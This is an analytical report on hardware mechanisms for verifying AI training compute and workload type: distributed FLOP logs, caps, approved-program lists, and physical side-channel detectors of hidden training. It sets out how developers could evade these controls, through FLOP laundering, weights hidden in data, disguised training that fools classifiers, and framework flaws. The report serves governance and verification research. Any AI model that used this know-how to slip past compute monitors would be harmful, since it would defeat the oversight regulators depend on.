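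Some caps apply to each training run rather than to a model's total training compute. MIRI's definition of a training run doesn't mention adding successive runs together. Read literally, it would let a developer put a model through 100 separate runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, each below the monitoring threshold, for a total of 9 × 10²³ FLOP, nine times the post-training cap. The drafters presumably did not intend this, but a chip would apply the rule as written. A cap on the model's total training compute closes the gap, provided the record of past runs stays attached to the model.

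### The distributed count

In flexHEG, Petrie and Aarne sketch a way to track training compute across chips. Each guarantee processor counts its own chip's operations and logs the work that other chips contributed to the data it holds.

The count begins with a restart, which clears all earlier work from the chip's memory. The guarantee processor then generates a random session ID and sets that session's count to zero. Whenever it sends data to another chip, it also sends its whole log. The recipient adds any sessions missing from its own log and keeps the higher count for any session that appears in both.

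A single running total would be simpler, but it would count some work twice. In Petrie and Aarne's example, chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back.

| Event | With a single total | With an entry for each chip |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 FLOP | A records 2,000 | A's log: A 2,000 |
| B receives A's data and performs 1,000 FLOP | B records 3,000 | B's log: A 2,000, B 1,000 |
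| A receives B's data | A adds 3,000 to its own 2,000 and records 5,000 | A's log: A 2,000, B 1,000 |

The entries in A's final log add up to 3,000, which is correct. The single total of 5,000 counts A's first 2,000 twice, and the error grows with every exchange. If A sent the data to B and back once more, with no further work by either chip, B would record 8,000 and A would record 13,000. Chips in a training run exchange data thousands of times, so a single total would soon be meaningless.

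Keeping the higher value works because a session's count never falls, so the higher of two values must be the more recent. A log that arrives late or twice therefore doesn't make the count wrong. Distributed databases use a similar structure, called a grow-only counter, to add up events across many machines.

The sketch below follows Petrie and Aarne's procedure but adds a comparison with a cap.

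```
when the chip powers on:
    SESSION := a new random ID
    LOG := a single entry, SESSION, with a count of 0

while the chip works:
    add its operations to the count for SESSION
    if the sum of LOG reaches CAP:
        follow FALLBACK (slow down or stop)

before sending data:
    attach a signed copy of LOG

when data arrives with a log R:
    MERGED := every entry in LOG or R, with the
              higher count where both list a session
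    if the sum of MERGED <= CAP:
        LOG := MERGED
        accept the data
    otherwise:
        reject the data
```

Each chip can apply the cap by itself, because its log covers everything that could have influenced the data it holds. Chips therefore do not have to lock the network during this check, unlike when they count the chips in a cluster. Suppose the cap is 10 units, chip X has done 6, and chips Y and Z have done 3 each. X can send its results to both Y and Z at once, which brings each of their logs to 9. If Y then tries to send its data to Z, the merged log comes to 12 (6 + 3 + 3), and Z rejects the data.

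During a large transfer, a chip might send its log, continue working, and let the new work influence data that it has not finished sending. Petrie and Aarne address this by adding an allowance to the log for work done during the transfer. If the chip uses up the allowance, the guarantee processor halts the transfer. Data arriving in the meantime waits until the transfer is over.

When a developer saves a model, the guarantee processor can attach a signed certificate with the full log. A chip that later loads the file continues from that log, so the record survives pauses and moves between clusters. Petrie and colleagues suggest giving outsiders only a signed statement that the total is below a limit, because a detailed log would show rivals how many chips the developer used and how much computation each one did.

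### How large the log gets

Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session ID and 12 for the count, plus one bit to show whether the source is a chip or outside data. Entries for a million chips therefore take about 28 megabytes, close to Petrie and Aarne's figure of roughly 30. An entry for outside data is larger because it includes a 32-byte fingerprint of the data.

They consider 30 megabytes insignificant next to the gigabytes that chips typically send each other. This is true of large transfers, such as 200 gigabytes of results exchanged between two groups of chips, where the log adds 0.015 percent. But chips that divide up a model's layers may exchange much smaller messages many times in each training step, and attaching 30 megabytes to a 10-megabyte message would quadruple the traffic. Sending the log once per step would reduce this overhead, but the guarantee processor would then have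 to hold back the data until the log arrived or add an allowance for work not yet reported.

Petrie and Aarne also suggest that intermediate devices could summarize groups of chips. One entry for 1,000 chips would take 28 bytes instead of 28 kilobytes. However, summaries avoid double counting only if the groups stay fixed, because the recipient could not tell that a summary already included a chip whose data also arrived by another route.

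The log also grows with each restart, which creates a new session. If 100,000 chips each restart 20 times during a project, the log will contain two million entries and take up 56 megabytes. A designer can limit the log's size by having chips reject any data that would push it past a set maximum.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists trustworthy reporting of training compute among the mechanisms that need more research. It notes that any such mechanism would have to work with many chip designs and network layouts.

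### Work hidden in outside data

A training run needs data from ordinary computers, which have no guarantee processor and keep no log. A developer could train a model up to the cap, copy the weights to an ordinary disk without their certificate, disguise them as training data, and load them into a new run. The new run's log would start at zero. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP laundering.

Encrypting everything that leaves the chips would make a trained model harder to use elsewhere, since an ordinary computer couldn't read its weights. But a developer must be able to get some results out, and another model can learn much of what the trained model knows by training on its answers.

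One remedy is to audit the data. The guarantee processor records the fingerprint and size of each file that enters. An auditor inspects the files, perhaps by checking random samples and tracing their sources, and signs the fingerprints of the ones people produced. The chip, or anyone who examines the log later, then compares the recorded fingerprints with the signed ones.

Sampling can work well against a crude attempt to hide weights in training data. Suppose a developer hides 200 gigabytes of weights, enough for a model with 100 billion weights, in 40 terabytes of training text. The hidden files make up 0.5 percent of the data, so an auditor who inspected 1,000 random samples of equal size would have more than a 99 percent chance of finding at least one piece. A careful developer could spread the weights across the least important digits of millions of ordinary photographs, where an auditor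 might not notice them even when inspecting the right files. Text from an earlier model is even harder to detect. The Commission's reason for exempting public synthetic data from the EU count also applies to auditors.

The other remedy is to impose a delay by admitting outside data only if its fingerprint is old enough. The developer can prove the fingerprint's age with a statement from an auditor or an entry in a public blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. Nobody has to judge what the data contains. The developer can still launder a model, but has to wait before continuing to train it.

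Petrie and Aarne give an example with a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP and a delay of three months. They calculate that a developer would need ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. This is slightly off, because ten segments of 10²⁶ FLOP have only nine gaps between them, so the developer needs nine restarts and 27 months of waiting. With 100,000 H100s, training adds about 15 days per segment, which brings the total to about 32 months.

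The wait delays each model but does not necessarily leave chips idle, because they could train other models in the meantime. A developer rotating among seven models could keep its chips busy throughout, with each model waiting 90 days while the other six trained in turn.

Whether 27 months is long enough depends on what else changes in that time. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, which would be a factor of about 12 over 27 months. A developer who obeyed the cap but used the latest methods could then achieve as much with 10²⁶ FLOP as a run of 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP would have achieved at the start. If the estimate is right, ordinary progress would weaken a fixed cap about as quickly as this kind of laundering would. MIRI's draft tries to prevent both by restricting research on algorithms and allowing officials to lower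 the thresholds.

A delay of months would also hurt honest developers, who would have to train on old news and old user conversations unless an auditor approved newer data. Petrie and Aarne would let small amounts of data enter without an explanation or a significant delay, provided the log recorded the amounts so that they could not build up.

They suggest that even a few seconds of delay might be enough to prevent two clusters from training one model in parallel, and with ordinary training methods it probably would be. But if the clusters exchange results only every 500 steps and each step takes 10 seconds, as in the earlier example of training over slow links, a five-second delay adds just 0.1 percent to the training time. A delay long enough to slow this kind of training significantly would also hold up ordinary users, who expect an answer within seconds.

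### Proving that no large run took place

A certificate for one model doesn't cover a developer's other models. A state that has promised not to train anything above 10²⁶ FLOP could show certificates for a hundred small models to a rival while a much larger one was being trained in the same building. To prove that no run exceeded the cap, the state has to account for everything its chips did, which is called compute accounting.

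The simplest version works like a financial audit. The owner declares all its chips, reads their counters at the start and end of a period, and lists the jobs that account for the difference. The records are good enough if the compute left unexplained is too small for a forbidden training run.

Suppose 100,000 H100s run for 90 days at 40 percent of top speed. Their counters will show about 6.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The owner must account for 84 percent of those operations to rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶, and 99.8 percent to rule out a run of 10²⁴, MIRI's cap. Estimates within the EU's 30 percent error margin could be off by 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to hide a run at California's threshold, so compute accounting needs accurate counters.

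Accurate compute totals are not enough if the owner lies about what the jobs are. Petrie and Aarne imagine a developer who claims that 80 percent of a data center's work is serving users and 20 percent is training, when all of it is going into one training run. In the example above, the false label would conceal about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An owner could also describe successive stages of one project as unrelated runs.

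The distributed count could be used to check compliance without trusting the labels. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a state could prove that no model above a threshold had ever been trained on a particular set of flexHEG devices. Each chip could store the highest total its log had ever reached in memory that survives a restart. If every chip signed a statement that its highest total was below 10²⁶, no larger run could have happened on those chips, apart from work laundered through outside data.

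This method, however, counts all work, including serving users. If 10,000 H100s served a model and all exchanged data, their shared log would grow by 10²⁵ operations every 15 days, so under a cap of 10²⁴ they would have to restart every day or so. A group of 72 H100s that exchanged data only among themselves would take more than six months to reach that cap. But if training had already used up the cap, the model could not be served at all. A practical cap would have to stop counting when training ends, which requires the chips to distinguish training from other work.

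The proof also covers only the chips on the list. A chip cannot detect that its owner has another 20,000 in a warehouse, so the chips alone cannot show that the list is complete. Scher and colleagues would establish this with supply-chain records, inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

The draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. MIRI calculates that a cluster of 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming 16-bit numbers and chips that always run at full speed. At 40 percent of full speed, it would take five years. But an H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and the draft counts 8-bit operations in full, so a cluster using them could reach the cap in half the time.

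### What the count misses

Petrie and Aarne point out that the log can miss work that leads to no message. For example, 100 chips might each generate one solution to a math problem, check it, and send it on only if it is correct. If 10 succeed, the recipient's log includes the work of those 10 chips and omits that of the other 90. The EU method counts all 100 attempts. If a single chip made all 100 attempts and sent the 10 correct solutions, its log would include all of the work. A developer can therefore lower the count by spreading the same work over more chips.

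A rule could require every chip in a job to report its count at the end, even if it had produced nothing useful. A chip that crashed would have to report after it restarted, so it would need to save its count regularly while running.

A cap on each model also allows systems that combine several models whose total compute exceeds the cap. Suppose a developer trains ten specialist models with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP each and writes a small program that sends each question to the right one. Each model is under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, but together they took 9 × 10²⁶. If the models exchanged drafts directly, on chips that enforced the cap, the total in their merged logs would exceed the cap and the chips would reject the data. If an ordinary computer relayed the text between them, the chips would treat it as outside data. Averaging the weights of several models into one is easier to handle, because the EU guidelines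 and the log both add up the compute of all the models involved.

A cap on training compute also does not limit how much compute a finished model uses, and many models give better answers when they work on a problem for longer. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes disagreement over whether thresholds should cover only the main training run or also post-training and everyday use. Including everyday use would make the total depend on the model's popularity, which has little to do with how dangerous it is.

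The count stops when weights move to hardware without a guarantee processor. Anyone can download an open model and continue training it on older chips, which will remain useful for years. A rule could require chips to release weights only in encrypted form and only to other flexHEG devices, but this would effectively ban open models above whatever size the rule covered.

Models that predate the rule have no log. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 existing models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Their proposal would allow people to keep using these models and add up to 10²³ FLOP of post-training. A chip could identify an old model by comparing the model's fingerprint with a stored list, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. An auditor would therefore need to establish where any weights came from if they had neither a certificate nor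 a matching fingerprint.

### Matching the count to the law

The log records everything that could have influenced a model. The EU guidelines exclude several kinds of work that did influence the model and include some that the log can miss.

| Type of work | EU guidelines | Distributed count |
|---|---|---|
| Failed experiments that only people learn from | Excluded | Excluded, if no data from them returns to the chips |
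| A test whose score goes back to the training chips | Excluded | Included |
| Training a reward model, which scores another model's attempts | Excluded | Included |
| Training a larger model that then teaches a smaller one | Excluded | Included |
| Rejected samples of private synthetic data | Included | Included, unless the chip that made them sends nothing |

These differences can be very large. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then trains a small one on its answers (distillation). Generating the answers and training the small model take another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the EU guidelines, the small model's total is 2 × 10²⁴, well below the 10²⁵ threshold. The total in its log will be 9.2 × 10²⁵, or 46 times as much.

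An authority could correct the log with signed credentials. After reviewing the project, it would sign a statement instructing the chips to leave the large model's training out of the small model's total. Checking the signature takes little code, but whoever holds the key can erase any amount of work from a model's record. Having the chips identify exempt work themselves would avoid that risk. To determine which operations served which purpose, they would need a compute graph, a record of the operations in a workload and the data passed between them.

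Without exemptions, a cap on training compute is a shared-record rule that needs only simple code. The chips add, compare and keep the higher of two numbers, and these operations stay the same when the cap changes. Adjusting the rule only requires changing a few stored values: the cap, a weight for each number format, the auditors' keys and the length of the delay. Memory use is bounded if the log has a maximum size. The code never has to run an unfamiliar program or judge what a model can do.

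Lawmakers could also bring the definition closer to what chips can measure by counting every operation that might have contributed to a model and raising the threshold to compensate. California's Department of Technology could consider this change when it recommends whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model, which it must do by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. SB 53 directs the department to take into account how simple the definition is to apply and whether people other than the developer can verify the result. A broad count would do better on both points, but it would treat a small model that learned from a large one as if it were large.

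## Restrictions on the type of workload

A practical cap on training compute requires chips to distinguish training from other work. Some proposed rules simply allow or forbid a type of work, so the chip has to determine which type its owner has given it.

Scher and colleagues restrict workloads by type throughout their draft treaty. It bans large training runs but allows inference (running a finished model to get answers). It also provides for a whitelist of approved training techniques, and for exemptions for activities that officials consider safe, such as work on medical technology or self-driving vehicles. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could block the training of particularly risky types of model above a low compute limit.

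### Four candidate rules

The table states four rules of this kind more exactly. The limit of 10²³ FLOP is only an example.

| Rule | What the chip has to detect | A hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Inference only: no program may change a model's weights | Whether a calculation changes any weights | A program leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones |
| No reinforcement learning above 10²³ FLOP | Whether the training rewards a model's own attempts, and how much compute it has used | One cluster generates the attempts and another trains on the successful ones |
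| Scientific simulation is exempt from other limits | Whether the work is a simulation and involves no AI training | A weather forecast uses an AI model for part of the calculation |
| Only approved models may run | Whether the weights and the program match approved ones | A developer fixes a harmless bug in the program |

The rule on reinforcement learning is hard to define. A developer can have a model attempt thousands of math problems, keep the correct solutions, and fine-tune the model on them. The model learns from its own successes, as in reinforcement learning, but the arithmetic is the same as in fine-tuning on solutions that people wrote. If the attempts came from another cluster, nothing on the fine-tuning chips shows whether a person or the model wrote the text. Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by counting reinforcement learning as one kind of training among others.

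The exemption for simulation is easier to approximate. The draft treaty would let officials restrict the precision of a chip's calculations to separate AI from other work. Many simulations need 64-bit numbers, while AI training usually runs on 16-bit or shorter ones, so a rule could exempt all 64-bit work. A chip that already counts operations by number format would need little else to apply this rule. An H100 can perform at most about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, compared with 989 trillion 16-bit ones, so a developer who used 64-bit numbers to pass off training as simulation would lose about 93 percent of the chip's speed. But the exemption would not cover simulations that use shorter numbers or include an AI model.

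### Approved lists and banned kinds

An inference-only rule can take two forms. It can permit only the programs on a list, after someone has checked that none of them trains a model, or it can permit every program except those that train models.

A chip can enforce the list with a check much like the one for licenses:

```
when the owner loads a program P with weights W:
    F := the fingerprint of P and W together
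    if F carries a valid signature from APPROVER_KEY:
        lock P and W against changes
        run P
    otherwise:
        follow FALLBACK (slow down or stop)
```

The chip stores one 64-byte key, however many workloads the approver signs. It could store the approved fingerprints instead, and 10,000 of them would take up 320 kilobytes. Calculating the fingerprint of 200 gigabytes of model weights would take 20 seconds at 10 gigabytes per second, but the chip has to do this only when it loads the model.

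The lock prevents the owner from swapping in another program after the check. Inference never changes the weights, so the guarantee processor can also recalculate their fingerprint at random times and compare it with the original.

This check does not depend on what the program does. The approver has to work that out beforehand, and a careless approval can defeat the rule. Some programs, such as interpreters for programming languages, carry out whatever instructions are in their input data. Signing an interpreter would in effect approve every program that anyone could write for it.

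A ban on a type of workload needs no approver, so a harmless new program can run immediately. But the chip then needs a test that correctly classifies programs that did not exist when engineers wrote the test. Someone who approves programs for a list must also classify each one, but can take weeks, consult experts, demand an explanation from the developer, and refuse to sign anything unclear. A chip that refused every program it could not classify would be enforcing something close to an approved list.

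### Predicting a program or reading its record

A perfect test for banned programs cannot exist. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, states that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no single procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it behaves that way.

No test can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever train a model. If such a test existed, it could be applied to a program that runs another program X, which does no training itself, and then trains a small model. The combined program will train a model only if X eventually finishes, so the test would also show whether X finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

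The theorem allows imperfect tests. A test can answer "don't know" for some programs or cover only programs in a restricted language, such as one without open-ended loops. A real chip also has limited memory, so an inspector could in principle check every state it might reach. But 80 gigabytes of memory has 2 to the power of 640 billion possible states, too many to check in practice. Petrie and Aarne consider it unclear how much the theorem matters for AI chips, which mostly perform simple operations on large blocks of numbers.

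A chip can avoid the problem by checking a record of what a program has already done. If the new program in the example has spent an hour running X, the record will show an hour of X and no training. Nobody has to know whether X will finish. If training starts later, the record will show it and the chip can stop the program then. A counter enforces a compute cap in the same way.

Interpreting a record still requires a definition of training, because a chip's memory contains numbers and nothing marks which of them are weights. A rule against multiplying by numbers that the program itself had calculated would block training, which multiplies by updated weights. It would also block ordinary text generation, because a language model stores intermediate results for earlier words and multiplies by them at every later step.

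A stricter rule could make the chip erase everything it calculated for a user's request when the request ends. Training requires results that last, so this would prevent most training without having to identify it. The rule would also need to limit the length of a request, or an owner could disguise a month of training as one long request. It would also interfere with useful features that reuse earlier results, such as storing a long document so that a user can ask about it again the next day.

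### Four ways to check a workload

Petrie and Aarne describe four approaches to checking workloads on flexHEG devices. The approaches differ in who makes the decision and in how much the developer has to change.

| Approach | Input | Decision | Likely errors | Burden on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs for auditors | Memory snapshots, code and input data | People judge the records afterwards | Auditors overlook a well-hidden violation | Reveals secrets and takes up engineers' time |
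| Automatic scanning | Power use, memory use, communication patterns, perhaps code | A classifier estimates the type of work | False alarms and missed violations | None, until a false alarm |
| Declared compute graphs | A list of every operation, which the device checks | Fixed rules applied to the list | Mistakes in the rules or gaps in the checking | Software must declare its operations |
| Restricted framework | Programs that use only the operations provided | The framework offers no forbidden operation | Security flaws in the framework | Developers must rewrite programs and give up some methods |

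To produce logs for auditors, a chip would record the contents of its memory at random times and store a fingerprint of each snapshot in secure hardware. In an audit, the developer would hand over the full snapshots, with the code and data that explain how the chip got from one to the next. The fingerprints would stop the developer from inventing a different history. One snapshot from each of 100,000 H100s would take up 8 petabytes (8 million gigabytes), but the fingerprints would need only 3.2 megabytes.

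Auditors can apply almost any rule people can agree on, including the one on reinforcement learning, but they learn a great deal about the developer's methods. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the logs on site, like an aircraft's black box, unless an incident occurs, or releasing them after a delay so that the secrets lose value. Neither option can stop a forbidden run in progress, so logs support verification but not enforcement.

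A developer who triggers a false alarm in automatic scanning may not want to prove innocence by revealing the workload. Petrie and Aarne propose that the developer could instead build a small, harmless program that sets off the same alarm. Missed violations are harder to deal with, because someone who has a copy of the classifier can keep adjusting a forbidden program until it passes, and a state could probably obtain a copy. The regulator can save measurements and rescan them later with better classifiers, which might deter a state that fears exposure but not one willing to break the agreement openly.

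They also suggest having a language model read the code and usage data on secure local hardware, so that nothing leaks. The model could recognize more complicated disguises than a statistical classifier could, but nobody could list in advance what it would permit.

A restricted framework prevents violations by leaving out the tools for them. If it has no operation for updating weights, its users cannot train a model. It can also require developers to enter facts such as the number of layers in a model, which makes a limit on that number easy to check. Adapting an existing library such as PyTorch would save work for the many AI developers who already use it. But PyTorch's designers did not build it to resist attacks by its users, and any flaw that gave a program direct access to the chip would let the program bypass the rule.

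### How large a compute graph gets

A typical entry in a compute graph might record that a chip multiplied the numbers in memory block A by those in block B and stored the result in block C. A checker can follow such entries backward to find everything that contributed to a result.

Developers can declare the whole graph before the work starts, which Petrie and Aarne call static declaration. The device can then reject a forbidden graph before doing any work. This suits a model that performs the same steps for every input, but not a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word to different parts of the network depending on the word. In dynamic declaration, the software declares each operation as it happens, so the graph contains the path the data took.

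Because a chip could run something other than what was declared, the guarantee processor would have to check the declaration by comparing it with the chip's instructions or repeating a random sample of the calculations. If it repeated one operation in 192, a developer who falsified 1,000 operations would have about a 0.5 percent chance of escaping detection. Sampling is therefore much more likely to catch a training run, which involves huge numbers of operations, than a single false entry.

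A kernel is a small program that a chip runs as one step, such as a large multiplication. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a chip runs about 10 kernels per second and that describing each one takes about 1 kilobyte, so each chip would produce about 10 kilobytes of graph data per second.

| Chips in the workload | Graph data per second | Graph data per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 KB | 0.9 GB |
| 100,000 | 1 GB | 86 TB |
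| 1,000,000 | 10 GB | 864 TB |

Three months of one chip's own entries would fit in 78 gigabytes, which is easy to store. Storage becomes difficult if every device needs a copy of the whole graph. With a million chips, each device would have to record 10 gigabytes per second, which Petrie and Aarne say is faster than a solid-state drive can write. The amount of data also depends on the number of kernels, and a workload that ran 1,000 short kernels per second would produce 100 times as much.

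Large clusters would therefore have to check the graph in pieces. Each device could analyze its own entries and pass on a short summary, perhaps whenever the developer saved the model. The log that counts training compute is one such summary. For an inference-only rule, the summary might be a single bit recording whether any operation has changed a weight. Other rules might need summaries that nobody has designed yet.

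The amount of logic needed to check a graph depends on how developers are allowed to describe their operations. AI chips perform a fairly small set of operations, so designers could put them in a fixed library and never have to change the checking code. Petrie and Aarne also consider letting developers describe operations in a general-purpose language such as C. The guarantee processor would then have to run unfamiliar code to check a result, which makes the rule a general-computation rule. A fixed library seems worth the inconvenience of waiting for an update to add any new operation.

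Petrie and Aarne recommend dynamic graphs as the main target for ambitious research because these graphs would protect secrets better than audits do and be harder to fool than classifiers. They expect the other approaches to be ready sooner.

### Detecting training from physical signals

Automatic scanning has the most experimental evidence of any approach. Training differs physically from inference because, after the model processes some data, the chip also calculates how each weight should change and then updates the weights. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic as inference for the same amount of text.

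In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 open models and 25 non-AI workloads. The weight update was the most recognizable part of training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already report, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once per second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated power-meter readings for a whole data center, where large training runs make power draw rise and fall roughly once per second.

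All three teams also tested attempts to disguise training.

| Study | Main result | Result against the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and other work | Detected 48–88% of the time, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy in identifying training | 43–87% detected when the disguise was new to the classifier and its designer had studied an earlier version |
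| Kimpson and colleagues (simulated) | At least 96% of runs detected, with 1% false alarms | As few as 27% of five-minute observations, but at least 87% of runs over a full day |

Disguises also increase the computing power a developer needs, so a classifier that a developer can evade may still make cheating expensive. Those that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. The one that worked best against the simulated power meter did not slow the chips, but in small experiments it made learning less efficient, so reaching the same result took 93 to 267 percent more compute. At those rates, a run that normally needs 10²⁶ FLOP would need between 1.9 × 10²⁶ and 3.7 × 10²⁶.

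Rahman and Tajdari let disguises and classifiers develop together over five rounds. Some new disguises often escaped detection at first, one group up to 94 percent of the time. Once the classifier had been trained on examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. A classifier without updates would therefore become less reliable as developers found its weaknesses. The updates could replace only the classifier's stored numbers and leave the code that applies them unchanged.

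The two teams that took measurements tested at most eight GPUs at once, while a frontier training run uses thousands. Rahman and Tajdari found disguised training easier to detect on several GPUs, where they caught at least 99.6 percent of it, than on one. This suggests that scale may help the regulator. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and inference may become more alike as AI designs change. A model that adjusted some of its weights while answering questions would be doing both training and inference.

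The sensor has to be trustworthy too. Rahman and Tajdari assumed that nobody had tampered with the readings. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that on current GPUs, a computer with high-level access can reset, forge or suppress such readings. The regulator's own probe avoids this weakness but requires access to the site. Sensors inside a flexHEG enclosure would also avoid it, if the enclosure resisted tampering.

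Performance counters can provide more detail about a workload than power measurements. Rahman and Tajdari cite a system called WAVE that identified types of inference with 87 to 93 percent accuracy from 24 counters, but reading them made programs take 13 to 54 times as long. Most of that delay comes from using a debugging tool, so dedicated circuits could be much faster. *ShadowScope* (2025) modeled a GPU with built-in monitoring and checking circuits, which slowed programs by an average of 4.6 percent.

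Work on network traffic is mostly proposals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that traffic within a server can reveal how its chips divide up the work, but both training and inference involve such division. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes taps that would record random samples of the data and kernels entering each chip, which inspectors could compare with the owner's declared code. Encryption between chips could make these samples unreadable. The taps might also confirm that approved weights fill most of a cluster's memory, which would leave little room for hidden work.

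Network limits can also make training impractical, which removes the need to detect it. Scher and colleagues would allow officials to slow the connections between chips to a speed adequate for inference but not for training. This is a fixed-parameter rule, and like other traffic limits, it would become less effective if developers learned to train over slow links. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes one-way connections that carry data only from the chips holding a model's early layers to those holding its later layers. Inference mostly sends data in this direction, while ordinary training also sends corrections back. These connections would probably require custom equipment, and it is unclear how easily an owner could get around them.

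### False alarms and declared work

An error rate that looks low in an experiment can be far too high for a chip that enforces a rule by itself. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3 percent of samples that contained no training. If 100,000 chips were serving users, it would flag about 3,000 at any moment, and a rule that stopped every flagged chip would soon halt the whole service. Slowing chips or alerting an inspector would do less damage. Waiting for several alarms in a row would also do less damage, but it gives hidden training more time and helps little if the same harmless program keeps setting off the alarm.

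Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the physical equivalent of an approved list. His detector learned the pattern of current that one H200 drew while running the owner's declared work, and it flagged anything that looked different. Although it was given no examples of training, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the samples that contained training, including training under five disguises. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among periods of inference, typically within three seconds.

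The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If that rate held for 100,000 chips, inspectors would receive about 11,000 false alarms per hour. One alarm is too little evidence to estimate the rate reliably, but a detector used on a large cluster would need a much lower rate than this.

Kimpson's detector flagged any work that was not on its list, so an alarm did not indicate whether the work was harmful. When he left out the recordings of a model reading users' prompts, which is an ordinary part of inference, the detector flagged every sample of that work. During undeclared work unrelated to AI, it was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time, while a classifier trained to recognize training raised no alarm.

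The list was the weakest point. When training made up about 5 percent of the recordings that set the alarm threshold, the detector missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. An inspector would therefore have to be sure that the chip did only declared work during the recordings. Kimpson used one small model on one chip, and a company that serves many models would have to record all of them.

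### Nvidia's mining limiter

In 2021, Nvidia tried to restrict one workload, cryptocurrency mining, on its gaming GPUs because miners were buying so many that gamers had trouble finding any. That February, it announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect the calculation used to mine Ethereum and cut the mining speed by about half, while games would still run at full speed. In May, it extended the limiter to several other models. Miners regained part of the lost speed within months, and by May 2022 publicly available software had restored all of it.

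Ethereum mining should have been much easier to recognize than AI training. Every miner had to perform the same published calculation because the network rejected any other result, whereas a developer can change almost every detail of a training run and still end up with a useful model. Miners also had a strong financial motive to defeat the limiter, as the owners of restricted AI chips would.

The case is good evidence that a detector on an ordinary GPU will not last long against determined owners. It is weaker evidence about flexHEG, because the gaming GPUs had no tamper-protected enclosure or separate guarantee processor. The case also suggests manufacturers may want workload restrictions for their own reasons. O'Gara and colleagues note that some customers have connected large numbers of gaming GPUs to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service. A working restriction would let Nvidia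 keep selling cheap chips for games without undercutting its data-center products.

Slowing a chip down once it has detected forbidden work is comparatively easy. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* describes small circuits that restrict a program's access to parts of the chip, such as its fast memory. They can cut AI performance by up to 80 percent, and the new speed stabilizes within 80,000 clock cycles, or 40 microseconds at two billion cycles per second. Better throttling would not have prevented the mining limiter's failure, and it would not make a classifier more accurate.

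### How much logic each version needs

The same restriction can fall into very different classes depending on how people write it.

| Version of the rule | Class |
|---|---|
| Run only programs and models that an approver has signed | Fixed-parameter |
| Exempt all work that uses 64-bit numbers | Fixed-parameter |
| Use only the operations in a restricted framework | Fixed-parameter, or bounded-memory if the order of operations matters |
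| Slow down if a classifier finds signs of training in the last 30 seconds of readings | Bounded-memory, with errors |
| No reinforcement learning above 10²³ FLOP, as defined by fixed patterns in a compute graph | Shared-record |
| The same rule, but developers may describe operations in their own code | General-computation |
| Reject every program that would ever train a model, and no others | Impossible for programs in general |

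A classifier doesn't need very flexible logic. It handles programs that nobody has seen before, but its code never changes, and it has to remember only a short series of measurements. Such a simple method makes errors, and giving the chip a more powerful processor would not make a ban error-free.

The reinforcement learning rule is a shared-record rule only if the parties accept a definition based on patterns in the graph. If they want the rule to cover any method with a similar effect, including methods invented later, someone will have to keep revising the definition. A signed update could deliver each revision without requiring the chip to interpret unfamiliar code.

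### What approved lists cost researchers

Approved lists add little work when chips do the same work for months. A company that serves ten models with one program needs ten signatures, and more whenever it updates the program. Delays can still be harmful, because an urgent security fix changes the program's fingerprint and the chips will reject the repaired version until the approver signs it.

Research is different because most of its workloads are new. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers who each run ten new versions of a program per day. If an expert needs an hour to review each version, the laboratory would need 1,250 experts working eight hours a day. An automatic reviewer would be faster, but it would have to judge programs nobody had seen before, which the list was supposed to avoid. It would at least have more time and computing power than a guarantee processor.

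Reviewers would also learn about the laboratory's unpublished ideas and could delay work they disliked. Rival states might find the power to approve research as contentious as the power to switch off chips.

Scher and colleagues reduce this burden by requiring no approval for training runs below 10²² FLOP, or about a week of computation on 16 H100s. Above that level, their whitelist covers techniques instead of exact programs, and officials can approve a set of small changes before a run begins. But a chip can't identify a technique from a fingerprint, so their draft has inspectors read the training code. A restricted framework could replace part of this inspection if it contained only the approved techniques.

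Whether the remaining drawback is acceptable depends on the rule's purpose. Scher and colleagues aim, in part, to block new training methods. An export-control authority that only wants to prevent certain companies from training very large models would gain little from blocking new methods, and doing so would make the chips much less attractive to other customers.

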